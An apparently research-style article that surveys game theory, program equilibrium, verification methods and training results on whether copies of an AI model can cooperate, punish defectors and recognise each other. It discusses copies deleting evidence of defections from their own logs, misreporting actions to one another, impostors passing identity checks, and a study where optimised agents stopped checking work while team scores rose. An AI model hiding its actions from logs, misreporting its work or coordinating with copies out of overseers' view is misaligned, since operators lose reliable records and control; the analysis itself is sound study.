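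Which case applies to two copies depends on the task. If each writes half of a program that is useless without the other half, a copy that works alone loses a lot, so l is likely to be larger than g. g is likely to be larger if either copy's work can largely replace the other's. In the two-copy game above, g and l are both 1, which is on the boundary between the two cases.

Changing what the record shows can remove this dependence. Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if players see only how their partner acted towards opponents who cooperated. Defections against defectors are then hidden, so a player can punish without damaging its own reputation. An operator could do this by logging a copy's action only when its partner did its share. If the log shows only that a job went badly, cooperation survives only if g is less than (l + 1)/2.

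Copies also come and go as their tasks start and end. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2022) models large populations in which new players replace old ones and records of past play are limited. It proves that these populations have stable equilibria under general conditions on the records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) finds that cooperation in this kind of model is easier when players have higher discount factors and when l is larger than g.

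That changes if players can delete entries. Pei assumes that a player can erase the latest signal from its own record but can't alter it. An extra entry then never hurts the player, who could have erased it. Once a player has a long enough good record, further good entries add almost nothing, so it starts to defect and deletes the evidence. If players stay in the game long enough, nearly all reach this stage, and average cooperation falls to almost zero. An agent that can edit its own memory files or work logs can also delete evidence of its defections, so other copies can rely on its record only if someone else keeps it.

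### When a report is believable

If copies can talk, they can try to pool what they have seen. In 1998, Olivier Compte and, separately, Kandori and Matsushima proved that patient players with private signals can sustain cooperation under broad conditions if they can make public announcements. In *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Sugaya (2012) shows that such players, if they can communicate, can reach any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than the one-round equilibrium. The only condition on what players see is individual full rank, which roughly means that each of a player's actions produces a statistically different pattern in what others see.

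Pooling signals makes the copies' verdicts much more accurate when their errors are independent. Suppose copy 3 contributes, and nine other copies each get a private signal about it with a 5% error rate. If they all announce their signals at once and go by the majority, they wrongly conclude that copy 3 defected only about once in 30,000 rounds. But if all nine read the same ambiguous log and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single copy.

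The copies also need a reason to tell the truth. Kandori and Matsushima solve this by making a player's future payoff independent of what it reports. The player then gains nothing by either lying or being honest, so even a slight disadvantage to reporting could keep it silent. In the running example, excluding a copy leaves everyone else's payoff unchanged, so a witness has no reason to accuse it falsely. But on a rate-limited service, cutting off one assistant makes the service faster for the rest, which gives each of them a motive to accuse.

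Majority voting limits what one liar can do. If the other eight witnesses are honest and copy 3 contributed, a false accusation changes the verdict only when those eight split evenly, which happens in about 0.04% of rounds. But five copies that lie together can convict anyone, and they don't need to conspire if their policy leads them to lie in the same circumstances.

Whether copies can punish together also depends on who can talk to whom. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, considers players who see and message only their neighbours in a network. Patient players can sustain every outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it, whatever the game's payoffs (apart from a technical condition), if and only if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. Otherwise a single player can stop news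 of a defection from reaching those who need it. Many agent systems have this weakness because one coordinating copy passes all messages between the workers.

Benso's protocol also has to deal with false accusations, because players earn a reward for taking part in a punishment. Every message carries a fresh random number. A neighbour that detects a lie, for example because the message reports a defection too recent for the news to have travelled that far, publishes the number to mark the message as false. This method is reliable but slow, with a communication phase of 119 rounds for ten copies in a ring. The protocol also assumes that each copy sees its neighbours' actions perfectly.

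Even informal gossip can greatly speed up punishment in a large group. In *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, players keep a blacklist of those they believe have defected against ordinary players, exchange lists with whomever they meet, and then defect against anyone on their list. With gossip, the required horizon grows with log N (about 14 for a million copies) rather than √N (a thousand). The blacklist plan is only an approximate equilibrium. For an exact one, Sugaya and Wolitzky need a more complicated plan that combines blocks with belief-free play.

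### What a shared policy settles

Game theorists usually assume that players know each other's strategies. This is a strong assumption for strangers, but copies with the same policy come closer to meeting it, because a copy can ask what it would do after a bad signal and expect another copy to do the same. However, a copy still doesn't know which signal the other received. Grim trigger failed between A and B even though each knew the other's plan, so sharing a policy does not remove the problem.

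Sekiguchi's solution requires players to randomise independently at the start, which two deterministic copies with the same context can't do. If A contributes, it knows that B is contributing too, so a bad signal must again be an error. Separate random draws, from sampling tokens or a random-number tool, solve this. A copy could also base its choice on something only it has seen, such as the last digits of a private task number. Belief-free plans require fresh draws of this kind throughout the game.

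Copies need a shared random number to decide when to restart, meaning when to forget past defections. Suppose an operator gives every copy the same random seed at the start. Each copy can then work out the whole restart schedule in advance. Defecting in the last round before a restart carries no penalty, so all copies defect. The round before that then has no future cooperation to protect, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round back to the previous restart. The copies therefore need a public random number that nobody can predict until they have acted.

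A public record avoids most of these complications. If every copy posts its signal to a log that all can read and none can edit, monitoring is public again, and a shared policy can supply the rule for punishing. Identical weights don't guarantee honest entries, though, because a copy working for one client may have a reason to post a false signal.

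## What would a copy have to verify about the others?

A shared policy can supply the rule for punishing, but a copy can rely on that rule only if the other agents really run the policy. An agent that introduces itself as "another copy of you" may be making any of four claims:

- **Same weights:** it runs the same model.
- **Same context:** it has the same instructions and has seen the same relevant facts.
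- **Honest report:** it took the action it says it took.
- **Mutual verification:** it has checked all of this about the copy it is talking to.

Suppose copies A and B have the same weights and use the same rate-limited service. A's client has told it to send no more than ten requests a minute. B's client has told it to finish by noon whatever it takes. B proves that its weights match A's, sends fifty requests a minute and reports ten. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show A what instructions B has or how many requests B sends. Even if B had the same instructions as A, it might report the wrong number, for instance if one of its tools resends failed requests without B's knowledge.

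Mutual verification matters when cooperation is conditional. Suppose copies A and B each contribute only if they have verified the other. If A verifies B but B's check of A times out, B holds back and A contributes alone. To avoid this, A needs to know that B's check succeeded, B needs to know that A knows this, and so on. Sending confirmations doesn't end this regress, because the last one may always have been lost.

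### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can avoid this regress by reading each other. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates only with exact duplicates of itself. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) developed the idea into a general theory. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and the programs read one another's text before choosing the actions. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

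The simplest example is "If the other program is the same as this one, cooperate; otherwise defect." In the two-copy game from the discussion of private signals, a copy that contributes loses 1 and the other gains 2. If both players submit this program, they get 1 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 0. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even in a single round, with no later rounds in which to punish defection.

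Tennenholtz extends this to any number of players. All submit the same text, which lists what each player does if the texts match and how the others punish player i if player i's text differs. Each program has access to its own player number, so one text can assign different roles. Any outcome the players can reach by choosing independently is a program equilibrium, provided it gives each player at least the payoff the others could hold it down to. In the running example, ten copies would submit "Contribute if all ten texts match; otherwise hold back." Each would get 0.5, and a player who submitted something else would get at most 0.

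When copies compare their texts, verification is automatically mutual, because if A's text equals B's, then B's equals A's. The comparison also covers their context if the texts include their instructions. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest treating prompts as the programs and language models as their interpreters. Comparing texts does not establish that the copies reported them honestly. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out the actions they choose, so something else must ensure that the copies take those actions.

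Harmless differences between programs break exact matching. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that changing a comment in the code is enough to break the match. In an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld gives the examples of an extra space and of a programmer who writes "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate". If each program has an independent 1% chance of a stray difference, cooperation fails about 10% of the time among ten programs and almost always among a thousand.

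Copies of one model share the same weights, but their prompts usually differ. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each managed by an AI system, that would both gain if each gave to fight global warming instead of cleaning up its own town. Each system may need code specific to its fund's causes, so their code could differ even if both were willing to cooperate.

Looser text comparisons can instead lead a program to cooperate with one that defects. Oesterheld recalls an early programming tournament in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. He thinks the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

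### Proving that the other will cooperate

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do rather than on how it is written. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study one such program, FairBot, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.

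Two FairBots might seem stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", the theorem guarantees that it can also prove P itself. The argument for two FairBots, 1 and 2, goes as follows:

1. By its code, FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 2 cooperates, and FairBot 2 does the same in reverse.
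2. A proof that both cooperate would therefore make both cooperate.
3. Step 2 has exactly the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "both cooperate" as P. So a proof that both cooperate exists, each program finds it, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. It also holds for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that use different axioms. A FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its axioms prove only true statements. A real program can't search forever, but the result still holds if it checks all proofs up to a large enough length.

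FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste. Before cooperating, their PrudentBot must also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits a program that always cooperates.

A FairBot doesn't need its opponent to have the same weights or context, because it checks the decision they produce. But this requires a proof about that decision, which Cooper and colleagues warn may be difficult or impossible to find when the opponent is a large neural network, such as a copy of a language model.

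### Running the other program

Running a program is easier than proving something about it, but two programs that each simulate the other before choosing a move will never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's move against it and copies that move.

When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a simulation. The program simulating it copies that move, as does each earlier program in the chain, so both real programs always cooperate. With ε at 1%, a decision takes 100 runs on average, including the real program's own.

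Now suppose one player submits a program that defects with probability q. In the two-copy game this saves it q on average. The other program copies those defections except when it cooperates outright, so it contributes less often by (1 − ε)q, and each contribution is worth 2. Defecting doesn't pay if

2(1 − ε) ≥ 1,

that is, if ε is at most 0.5. Grim trigger needed a discount factor of at least 0.5 in the same game, and here 1 − ε takes the place of δ. Cooper and colleagues explain that the chain of simulations works like a repeated game, so the program can respond to a defection before the only real round takes place.

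A larger ε saves computation but makes the program easier to exploit:

| ε | Average runs per decision | Payoff from always defecting against it | How often two such programs cooperate with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.02 | 54% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.20 | 74% |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.80 | 89% |

The last column assumes that every run, real or simulated, has an independent 5% chance of doing the opposite of what the program intended. In a long chain, errors can occur at many points, and each program copies the errors made further down the chain. The pair is then no longer in equilibrium. At an ε of 1%, a player would raise its payoff from 0.54 to 0.86 by submitting a program that always tries to contribute, which would tempt the other player to exploit it.

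The simulated program must also be unable to tell that it is in a simulation, because a copy that could tell might cooperate there and defect outside it. This is easy to arrange for a short program whose only input is another program. For an agent with tools, the simulation would have to reproduce its files, its messages and the services it calls.

### More than two programs

With three players, the natural extension is for each program to simulate both of the others. Each run then starts almost two new ones on average, so the number of simulations grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues show that if each program cooperates outright with probability ε below 0.5, the chance of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε is 1%. Ten programs that each simulated the other nine would have to cooperate outright at least eight-ninths of the time to be sure of finishing, and they would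 then respond to defection too rarely to deter it.

A program can instead simulate one other player chosen at random and copy it. Cooper and colleagues find that this sustains cooperation in a three-player dilemma for any ε up to 1/3. In the running example, the same method works when

ε ≤ N/(N² − 2N + 2).

The limit is 0.12 for ten copies and 0.001 for a thousand. Each decision therefore takes at least 8 runs on average in the smaller group and about 1,000 in the larger one. The chains of simulation must be longer in a large group because a single defector is harder to find at random.

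This works because the copies respond to a defection by holding back from everyone, so they don't need to know who started it. They would need to know that if they punished only the defector. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can punish only by taking 3 from player 2 and giving it to player 3, or the reverse. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether to punish player 2 or player 3, because player 2 may have defected only in response to a defection it saw when simulating player 3.

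One solution uses a sequence of random numbers that all the programs can see. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a small threshold, ε, and treats that count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. At position zero it makes its opening move. Otherwise it simulates every program at all earlier positions, by giving them the same sequence with numbers removed from the beginning. Because the sequence is shared, all the simulations stop together, and each program sees the full order of events. If the programs save and reuse results, ten of them with an ε of 1% need about 990 simulations on average. If they don't, the expected running time is infinite.

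With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives every player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Without them, the programs still work in games like the running example, where each action adds to the payoffs independently of the other actions, but they can fail where punishers must act together. Cooper and colleagues describe three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. A pirate who runs off with 14 leaves the others with nothing, and only two lawyers hired at the same time can force a fair split. Pirates who simulate one another with separate random numbers notice a defection on different occasions, so one often hires a lawyer when the other doesn't. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that learns about the others only by simulating them can guarantee full cooperation in this case.

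### One number for similarity

Reading or running another agent's whole program requires a lot of access. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) examines what two agents can achieve if they see only one number, which measures how differently their policies handle the current decision. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might infer it from a shared code base.

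In the main example, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives oneself 1. Each player chooses a threshold for its agent. The agent sees a number equal to the distance between the two players' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and it cooperates if that number is no higher than its own threshold. If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate.

Suppose one player lowers its agent's threshold from 1 to 0.9. The distance between the agents is now 0.1, so that player's agent cooperates only when the noise is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. The other agent's threshold is still 1, but the distance raises the number it receives, so it cooperates only 90% of the time. The first player gains 0.2 because its own agent defects more often, but loses 0.3 because the other agent does too. In the two-copy game, where cooperation is worth 2 instead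 of 3, the gain and loss cancel exactly.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when both players see a single number for how different they are, even just 0 or 1, a suitable measure of difference can make any outcome an equilibrium if each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold it down to. But the measure may have to be strange, such as one that reports two exact copies as different. For more natural measures, which always rate copies as most alike, they prove that the best equilibrium of a symmetric game like this one gives both players the same payoff, which avoids some of the disagreement over which equilibrium to play.

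They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. The networks played a harder version of the dilemma, in which cooperating meant matching a complicated function. Full cooperation scored −1 and full defection −5. When two networks simply took turns learning the best response to each other, all 26 runs ended at or very close to mutual defection. In another 28 runs, the researchers first trained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. Partial cooperation emerged in 26 of these runs, and the average score across all 28 was −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after this initial training, then unlearned some of that cooperation. They were trained for only one game, and the researchers calculated their similarity directly, which two deployed language models could not easily do for each other.

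A similarity score of this kind covers both weights and context, as far as they affect the decision. Two copies with identical weights but different clients would get a poor score if their instructions made them act differently.

### Inferring the policy from behaviour

When nobody supplies a score, an agent can compare the other's actions with what a cooperative policy would do. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, study this for two agents that keep learning while they interact. The people who deploy the agents agree on a measure of joint welfare, and each agent learns to maximise it. If one agent finds that the other has departed from this plan, it punishes the other for a limited time.

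Under what they call perfect policy monitoring, each agent can verify whether the other's actions follow from the agreed learning method. They prove that cooperation is then an equilibrium, under several technical assumptions. Under imperfect policy monitoring, the agent has to infer this with a statistical test:

1. It estimates the policy the other agent would have if it were cooperating.
2. It separately finds the policy that best fits the other's recent actions, without assuming cooperation.
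3. It draws 50 random samples of 20 from the last 200 actions, and compares how well the two policies explain each sample.
4. If the cooperative policy does worse in nearly all of the samples, it concludes that the other agent is defecting. To avoid hasty verdicts, it averages this result over 20 steps.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two agents using the test learned to cooperate, and they punished an ordinary learner that pursued only its own payoff. They also cooperated in a game where each agent gains by picking up coins but hurts the other by taking coins of the other's colour. Punishment worked against an ordinary learner in that game too, but both agents ended up with very low payoffs.

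The test can also raise false alarms in the coin game, because an agent can often reach its own coin by several equally good paths. If it takes a path the other agent didn't expect, the test counts this as a defection even though it harmed nobody. Clifton and Riché avoided this by training the agents to keep their choices varied, and they report that the experiments needed a fair amount of tuning. Copies with the same weights are more likely to expect the same path, but random draws or a different prompt can still lead one copy to take a path the other didn't expect.

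The test assumes that each agent sees all of the other's actions and rewards. Without accurate records of behaviour, it can't be used to infer anything about policy, so it can't replace an honest report.

### Which model produced this output?

Copies of a deployed language model usually communicate through messages, so a copy may first need to determine which model wrote a message it receives. It could look for evidence in three places.

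In *inference verification*, a checker that has the model's weights runs the recorded context through them again to see whether the message is a plausible output. Because of rounding differences, the checker has to tolerate some mismatch, and the more it tolerates, the more easily a similar model passes. The checker also needs the full context, which may include a client's private instructions. A successful check shows only that the model wrote the message, not that its contents are true. If copy B sends fifty requests and then writes "I sent ten requests", the message will still pass.

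In *hardware attestation*, a secure processor calculates a short fingerprint of the software and data loaded onto it, and signs the fingerprint with a key the manufacturer installed. If the fingerprint covers the weights and the system prompt, another agent can confirm both without reading them. If the attested software also controls the agent's tools and signs a record of each call, the record can back up an honest report of what the agent did. These checks work only if the key stays secret. Fingerprints also bring back the problem of exact matching, because a provider that rounds the weights to save memory gets a completely different fingerprint for a model that behaves almost the same.

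The easiest method is *self-recognition*, in which a copy reads a message and judges whether its own model wrote it. How reliable a positive judgement is depends on what share of messages come from copies. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its own messages and wrongly identifies 10% of other models' messages as its own. If half of all messages come from copies, its positive judgements are correct 90% of the time. If only a tenth do, this falls to 50%. Another model can also imitate the style, and a copy whose client asked for an unusual style may go unrecognised.

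The methods cover different parts of what a copy needs to know:

| Method | Same weights | Same context | Honest report | Mutual verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing program texts | Yes, if included | Yes, if included | No | Yes |
| Proof or simulation | Not needed | Not needed | No | Yes |
| Similarity score | Only as it affects the decision | Only as it affects the decision | No | Yes, if both see it |
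| Testing behaviour | Only indirectly | Only indirectly | No | No |
| Inference verification | Yes, with some error | Only with the full record | No | No |
| Hardware attestation | Yes | If the fingerprint covers it | If it covers the tools | If both exchange it |
| Self-recognition | Weak evidence | No | No | No |

Most of these methods don't show whether an agent did what it says it did. Random audits check that directly, but they don't reveal why a copy failed to contribute.

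### What verification replaces, and what a false match costs

Verification lets copies respond to a defector before it defects. Suppose each copy in the two-copy game contributes only if the other passes a check. A genuine copy passes with probability a, and a program that always defects passes with probability b. Two genuine copies each average 2a − a = a. A player who submits the defecting program instead averages 2b. Defecting doesn't pay if

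a ≥ 2b.

If genuine copies pass the check 95% of the time, it deters defection even when it wrongly accepts 47% of defecting programs. Deterrence doesn't depend on future rounds, and a wrongly rejected copy loses cooperation only in the current round.

But the check has to cover a copy's instructions as well as its weights. If it tests only weights, a client can deploy a genuine copy with instructions to defect. That copy passes as often as any other, so b equals a, and the client averages 1.9 instead of 0.95. A more accurate weight check only helps the defector, because other copies then trust it more often.

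Verification also avoids the losses from false alarms. If ten copies with a 5% error rate could verify that all of them intend to contribute, they could ignore accidental failures and keep the full 0.475 a round, instead of losing 0.115 of it to an alarm set at two failures. They would have to repeat the check whenever a change in a copy's context might affect its decision, which for a working agent could be after every message.

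A group that ignores failures is very vulnerable to a false match. If an impostor joins the ten, it gains an extra 0.36 every round, and the other nine lose a total of 0.81. They see one more failure than usual and attribute it to chance. Under a punishment scheme, the impostor's defections would at least make an alarm more likely.

Copies with the same weights may also make the same mistake about an impostor. If a thousand unrelated agents each had an independent 1% chance of accepting it, about ten would be fooled. But a thousand copies applying the same check to the same evidence may all accept it, and someone who finds a disguise that works on one copy can use it on the rest. Occasional audits would limit the damage, since they can catch an impostor withholding effort even after it has passed an identity test.

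## Does training on shared weights teach copies to cooperate or to defect?

Training produces the policy that copies share, and it can teach them either to contribute or to hold back. What they learn depends mainly on how the training method credits rewards to actions.

### Which reward goes to which action

Suppose N copies play a single round of the running example, without errors. Each contributes with probability θ, one parameter that they all share, and each makes its own random draw. Training uses a *policy gradient* method, which makes an action more likely if higher rewards tend to follow it. If the method credits each action only with that copy's own reward, the learning signal for contributing is

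1/N − 0.5,

which is the gain from holding back with its sign reversed. If the method credits each action with the group's total reward, the signal is

1 − 0.5,

because a contribution adds 1 to the group's payoffs in total and costs 0.5. For ten copies, the signals are −0.4 and +0.5. The first drives θ to 0, where every copy earns nothing. The second drives it to 1, where every copy earns 0.5.

Training on each copy's own reward therefore lowers that reward. When all copies contribute with probability θ, each expects a payoff of 0.5θ, which increases with θ. Raising θ makes a copy contribute more often, which lowers its payoff by 0.4 per unit of θ, but it also makes the other nine contribute more often, which raises its payoff by 0.9 per unit. The method leaves out the second effect because it never credits one copy's reward to another copy's action. Crediting every copy's reward to all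 ten actions includes that effect, and is equivalent to training on the group's total reward.

Correlated decisions can have the same effect as a group reward. Among ten copies, contributing raises a copy's own expected reward once ρ, which measures how well its choice predicts the others', exceeds the earlier threshold of 0.44. If all ten used the same random draw during training, they would always act alike and would learn to contribute from their own rewards. With separate draws, ρ is zero, so the copies learn to choose as a causal reasoner would.

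A group reward can also fail because of how the training code compares rewards. Many training methods for language models compare each reward with the average over a set of attempts. If that set is the ten copies in one round, they all receive the same group total, so every reward equals the average and there is no training signal. The code has to compare rewards across separate plays of the game.

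*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result about learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the best one. It covers environments where rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its action, as they do when other copies run the same policy. If such a learner settles on a policy and its value estimates become accurate for every action, then each action it takes must be the best one available, given that policy. In the running example, holding back is better by 0.4 at every θ, so the learner can only settle on never contributing.

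A learner can avoid this result in two ways. If it stops trying other actions, it may keep contributing because it never finds out that holding back brings a higher reward. It can also assign values to whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learners of this second kind usually settle on the policy with the highest expected reward. For example, an operator who tried θ = 0.6 and then θ = 0.7 on all ten copies would see each copy's average payoff rise from 0.30 to 0.35.

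### What a group reward achieves

When all copies receive the same reward, shared weights are an advantage. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, prove that if no small change to the shared strategy improves the common reward, no single copy can improve it by changing its own strategy alone, even by a lot. Their argument runs as follows:

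1. Suppose one copy could raise the common reward by switching to some action.
2. Let every copy shift a tiny probability towards that action.
3. Nearly always, this changes either no copy's action or exactly one copy's, and a change by one copy raises the reward on average.
4. The small shared change would therefore have been an improvement, which contradicts the starting assumption.

The result can still be poor. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If the taxis must follow the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, and half the time they both make the same trip. Retraining only one taxi doesn't help because the other is still tossing a coin, so training has to change both.

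Sharing weights also makes a group reward easier to learn from. Suppose copies contribute half the time, and training credits each action with the group total minus the total's average. If each copy has its own weights, most of the variation in the total comes from other copies' choices. With ten copies, the noise in one copy's update from a single round is 3 times as large as the signal, and with a thousand copies it is 32 times as large. If the copies share weights, one update uses all their actions, and the noise is at most about 1.4 times the signal at any group size.

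For copies to learn to contribute, though, the reward must include the payoffs of enough of the group. Suppose ten copies serve two clients, and training credits each copy with the total payoff of its own client's copies. For a client with m copies, the signal for contributing is m/10 − 0.5. If one client has six copies and the other has four, and the policy can tell the clients apart, the six learn to contribute and the four learn to hold back. With five copies each, the signal is zero for both clients.

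Rewarding copies for a group result may also teach them to reach it without contributing. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) built a game in which an agent can pay to look up a hidden danger in another agent's case and then post a warning. A program rewrote Muse Spark 1.1's prompt to raise a score based mostly on whether the team succeeded. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid for a lookup fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the cases used for optimisation, the dangerous option always had the highest visible value, so agents could avoid it without looking. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when it was reversed. An operator who wants copies to check each other's work therefore has to measure the checking as well as the result.

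### Learning to punish

In a repeated game, training a copy on its own reward can lead it to contribute if the other copies respond to what it does. We can see when this happens in the two-copy game with private signals, where signals are wrong 5% of the time and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Suppose the shared policy contributes with probability x after a good signal and y after a bad one.

Contributing costs a copy 1 now. It also makes a good signal 90 percentage points more likely, which raises the other copy's chance of contributing next round by 0.9(x − y). That contribution is worth 2, discounted by 0.9. Contributing pays when

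0.9 × 2 × 0.9 × (x − y) > 1,

or when x − y is more than about 0.62.

This condition doesn't depend on which signal the copy itself has just seen, so training on its own rewards pushes x and y in the same direction. If the policy starts with x at 0.9 and y at 0.5, the gap between them is too small to deter defection, so both probabilities fall and the copies learn to defect. If it starts with x at 0.95 and y at 0.1, both rise. Since x can't exceed 1, y rises further than x, and the copies become more forgiving until the gap shrinks to 0.62. Contributing and defecting then earn the same reward, so training stops changing either probability. Own-reward training can thus preserve a threat that is already strong, but it weakens the threat to the minimum that deters defection.

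A public signal gives a different result. If all ten copies in the running example respond to a published count by holding back together, a copy that tries to contribute during the punishment loses 0.36 on average, so training on its own reward teaches it to hold back too.

### Agents that watch their own rewards

An early approach built the punishment rule into the agent. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, trained small neural networks to play against each other, once for their own reward, which produced selfish policies, and once for the sum of both rewards, which produced cooperative ones. They then combined the two policies in a single agent that plays cooperatively while its accumulated reward stays above a threshold and selfishly when its reward falls below, so it never needs to see what its partner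 does. The threshold lies between what the agent would expect to earn with a cooperative partner and with a selfish one.

They tested this in a fishing game between two agents on opposite sides of a lake. Fish mature as they swim across, and their value rises from 1 to 3. Each agent does best by catching everything on its side, but both do better if both leave the young fish alone. Two cooperative agents averaged 141, two selfish ones 64, and two that used the threshold 125. A partner earned 64 more by cooperating with a threshold agent than by cheating it.

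The method works less well when harm is rare but severe. In a version of the video game Pong, a player who scored gained 1 point and the other lost 2. In a riskier version, the other player instead had a 10% chance of losing 20, the same average loss. Over 1,000 time steps of the riskier version, cheating the threshold agent earned 5.7 points more than cooperating with it, because the agent often took too long to notice. With an agent that judged its partner's actions directly, cooperating was still the better choice.

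In the running example, a copy can calculate the count from its own payoff, so its rewards give it the same information as the count. Suppose one copy always tries to defect, the others err 5% of the time, and another copy wants the chances of a false alarm and of a missed defector each to be at most 5%. That copy needs about 6 rounds of rewards in a group of ten, 630 in a group of a thousand and 630,000 in a group of a million.

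Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, under certain conditions, their threshold makes cooperation the better long-run choice for a partner. But they wrote the rule for switching between the two policies themselves, and used training only to produce the policies and the figures for the threshold. Their work shows that an agent can enforce cooperation when it observes little, but not that it would learn to do so.

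### Pricing programs that learned price wars

Economists have found that simple learning programs can discover punishment without such a rule. They usually use *Q-learning*, in which a program keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation and sometimes tries actions at random. In 2021, Emilio Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning programs into a market adapted from Green and Porter's model, where firms see a noisy price. Given enough time, the programs learned to collude without being told to and without communicating. They responded to low prices with temporary price wars that were harsh at first and then faded, whether a deviation or weak demand had caused the low prices.

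The later paper *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2023) looked more closely at the strategies Q-learning programs learn, but in a simpler game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player sees exactly what the other did. Cooperation appeared only where the payoffs and discount factor allowed a cooperative equilibrium, and it became more common as either the reward for cooperating or the discount factor rose. The programs hardly ever learned grim trigger. Some learned tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Others learned to cooperate only if both players had made the same move in the previous round, which lets a pair return to cooperation after a mistake.

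These programs cooperated even though each was trained on its own rewards, so such training doesn't always lead to defection. However, each program had its own table of values, with separate entries for a handful of situations. Copies of a language model share millions or billions of weights and use them in every situation, so the result may not carry over to them.

### Language models trained against themselves

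The closest test so far ended in defection. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open-weight models against copies of themselves in three repeated two-player games. With standard reinforcement learning on each player's own reward, all the models came to play greedily, including those that started out more cooperative. In one game, players privately learned how much they valued ten coins, exchanged messages, and then proposed a split. The trained copies told each other the truth about their values, then each claimed all the coins.

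Training on the sum of both rewards taught copies to cooperate even with greedy partners. In the coin game, two such copies averaged 49.9 a round, close to the maximum, while two greedy ones averaged 27.5. But when a cooperative copy met a greedy one, the cooperative copy got 17.5 and the greedy one got 50.6. A group reward can therefore be enough to sustain cooperation among copies that only meet each other, but it leaves them open to exploitation by outsiders.

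Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turns out than expected. The method reinforces actions that help the other player if the player taking them has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the other player if it has done worse. In the coin game, two of the resulting copies averaged 41.6, and one that played a greedy opponent got 26.2 to the opponent's 30.0. When the researchers trained a new agent to do as well as possible against one of these copies, it learned to cooperate. A similar agent trained against the larger model GPT-OSS-120B learned to exploit it, sometimes by misstating the rules.

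Reciprocity here comes from the training method, which requires information about how well the other player is doing, though the trained copy does not. The method was also unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs on a different model family broke down. The games had only two players, who saw both proposals after every round of the coin game, so the experiment doesn't show whether copies can learn to punish defection when they see only a total or a noisy private signal.

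Ordinary training for assistants may also change how copies treat each other, even if it never pairs them. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of open-weight models at three stages: after initial training on text, after training on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds. In a public goods game where players saw up to forty past rounds and got back 0.4 of each unit they contributed, the average contribution rate was 57% at the first stage, 34% at the second and 31% at the third.

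Across six games, extending the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered the copies' cooperation by about 1 percentage point at the first training stage, 8 at the second and 11 at the third. The first-stage models may have been less responsive to payoffs rather than better at sustaining cooperation, since their contribution rate hardly changed when the return on a contribution doubled from 0.4 to 0.8. Liu and colleagues also compared finished models, so their results don't show which part of the later training caused the difference.

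### Threats that copies seldom carry out

If a threat works perfectly, copies never carry it out, so training never tests whether they still would. For example, under grim trigger with perfect detection and no errors, all copies contribute in every round, so no training example shows what to do after a defection. Bell and colleagues' result doesn't settle what they would do then, because it constrains a learner's behaviour only in situations that keep recurring.

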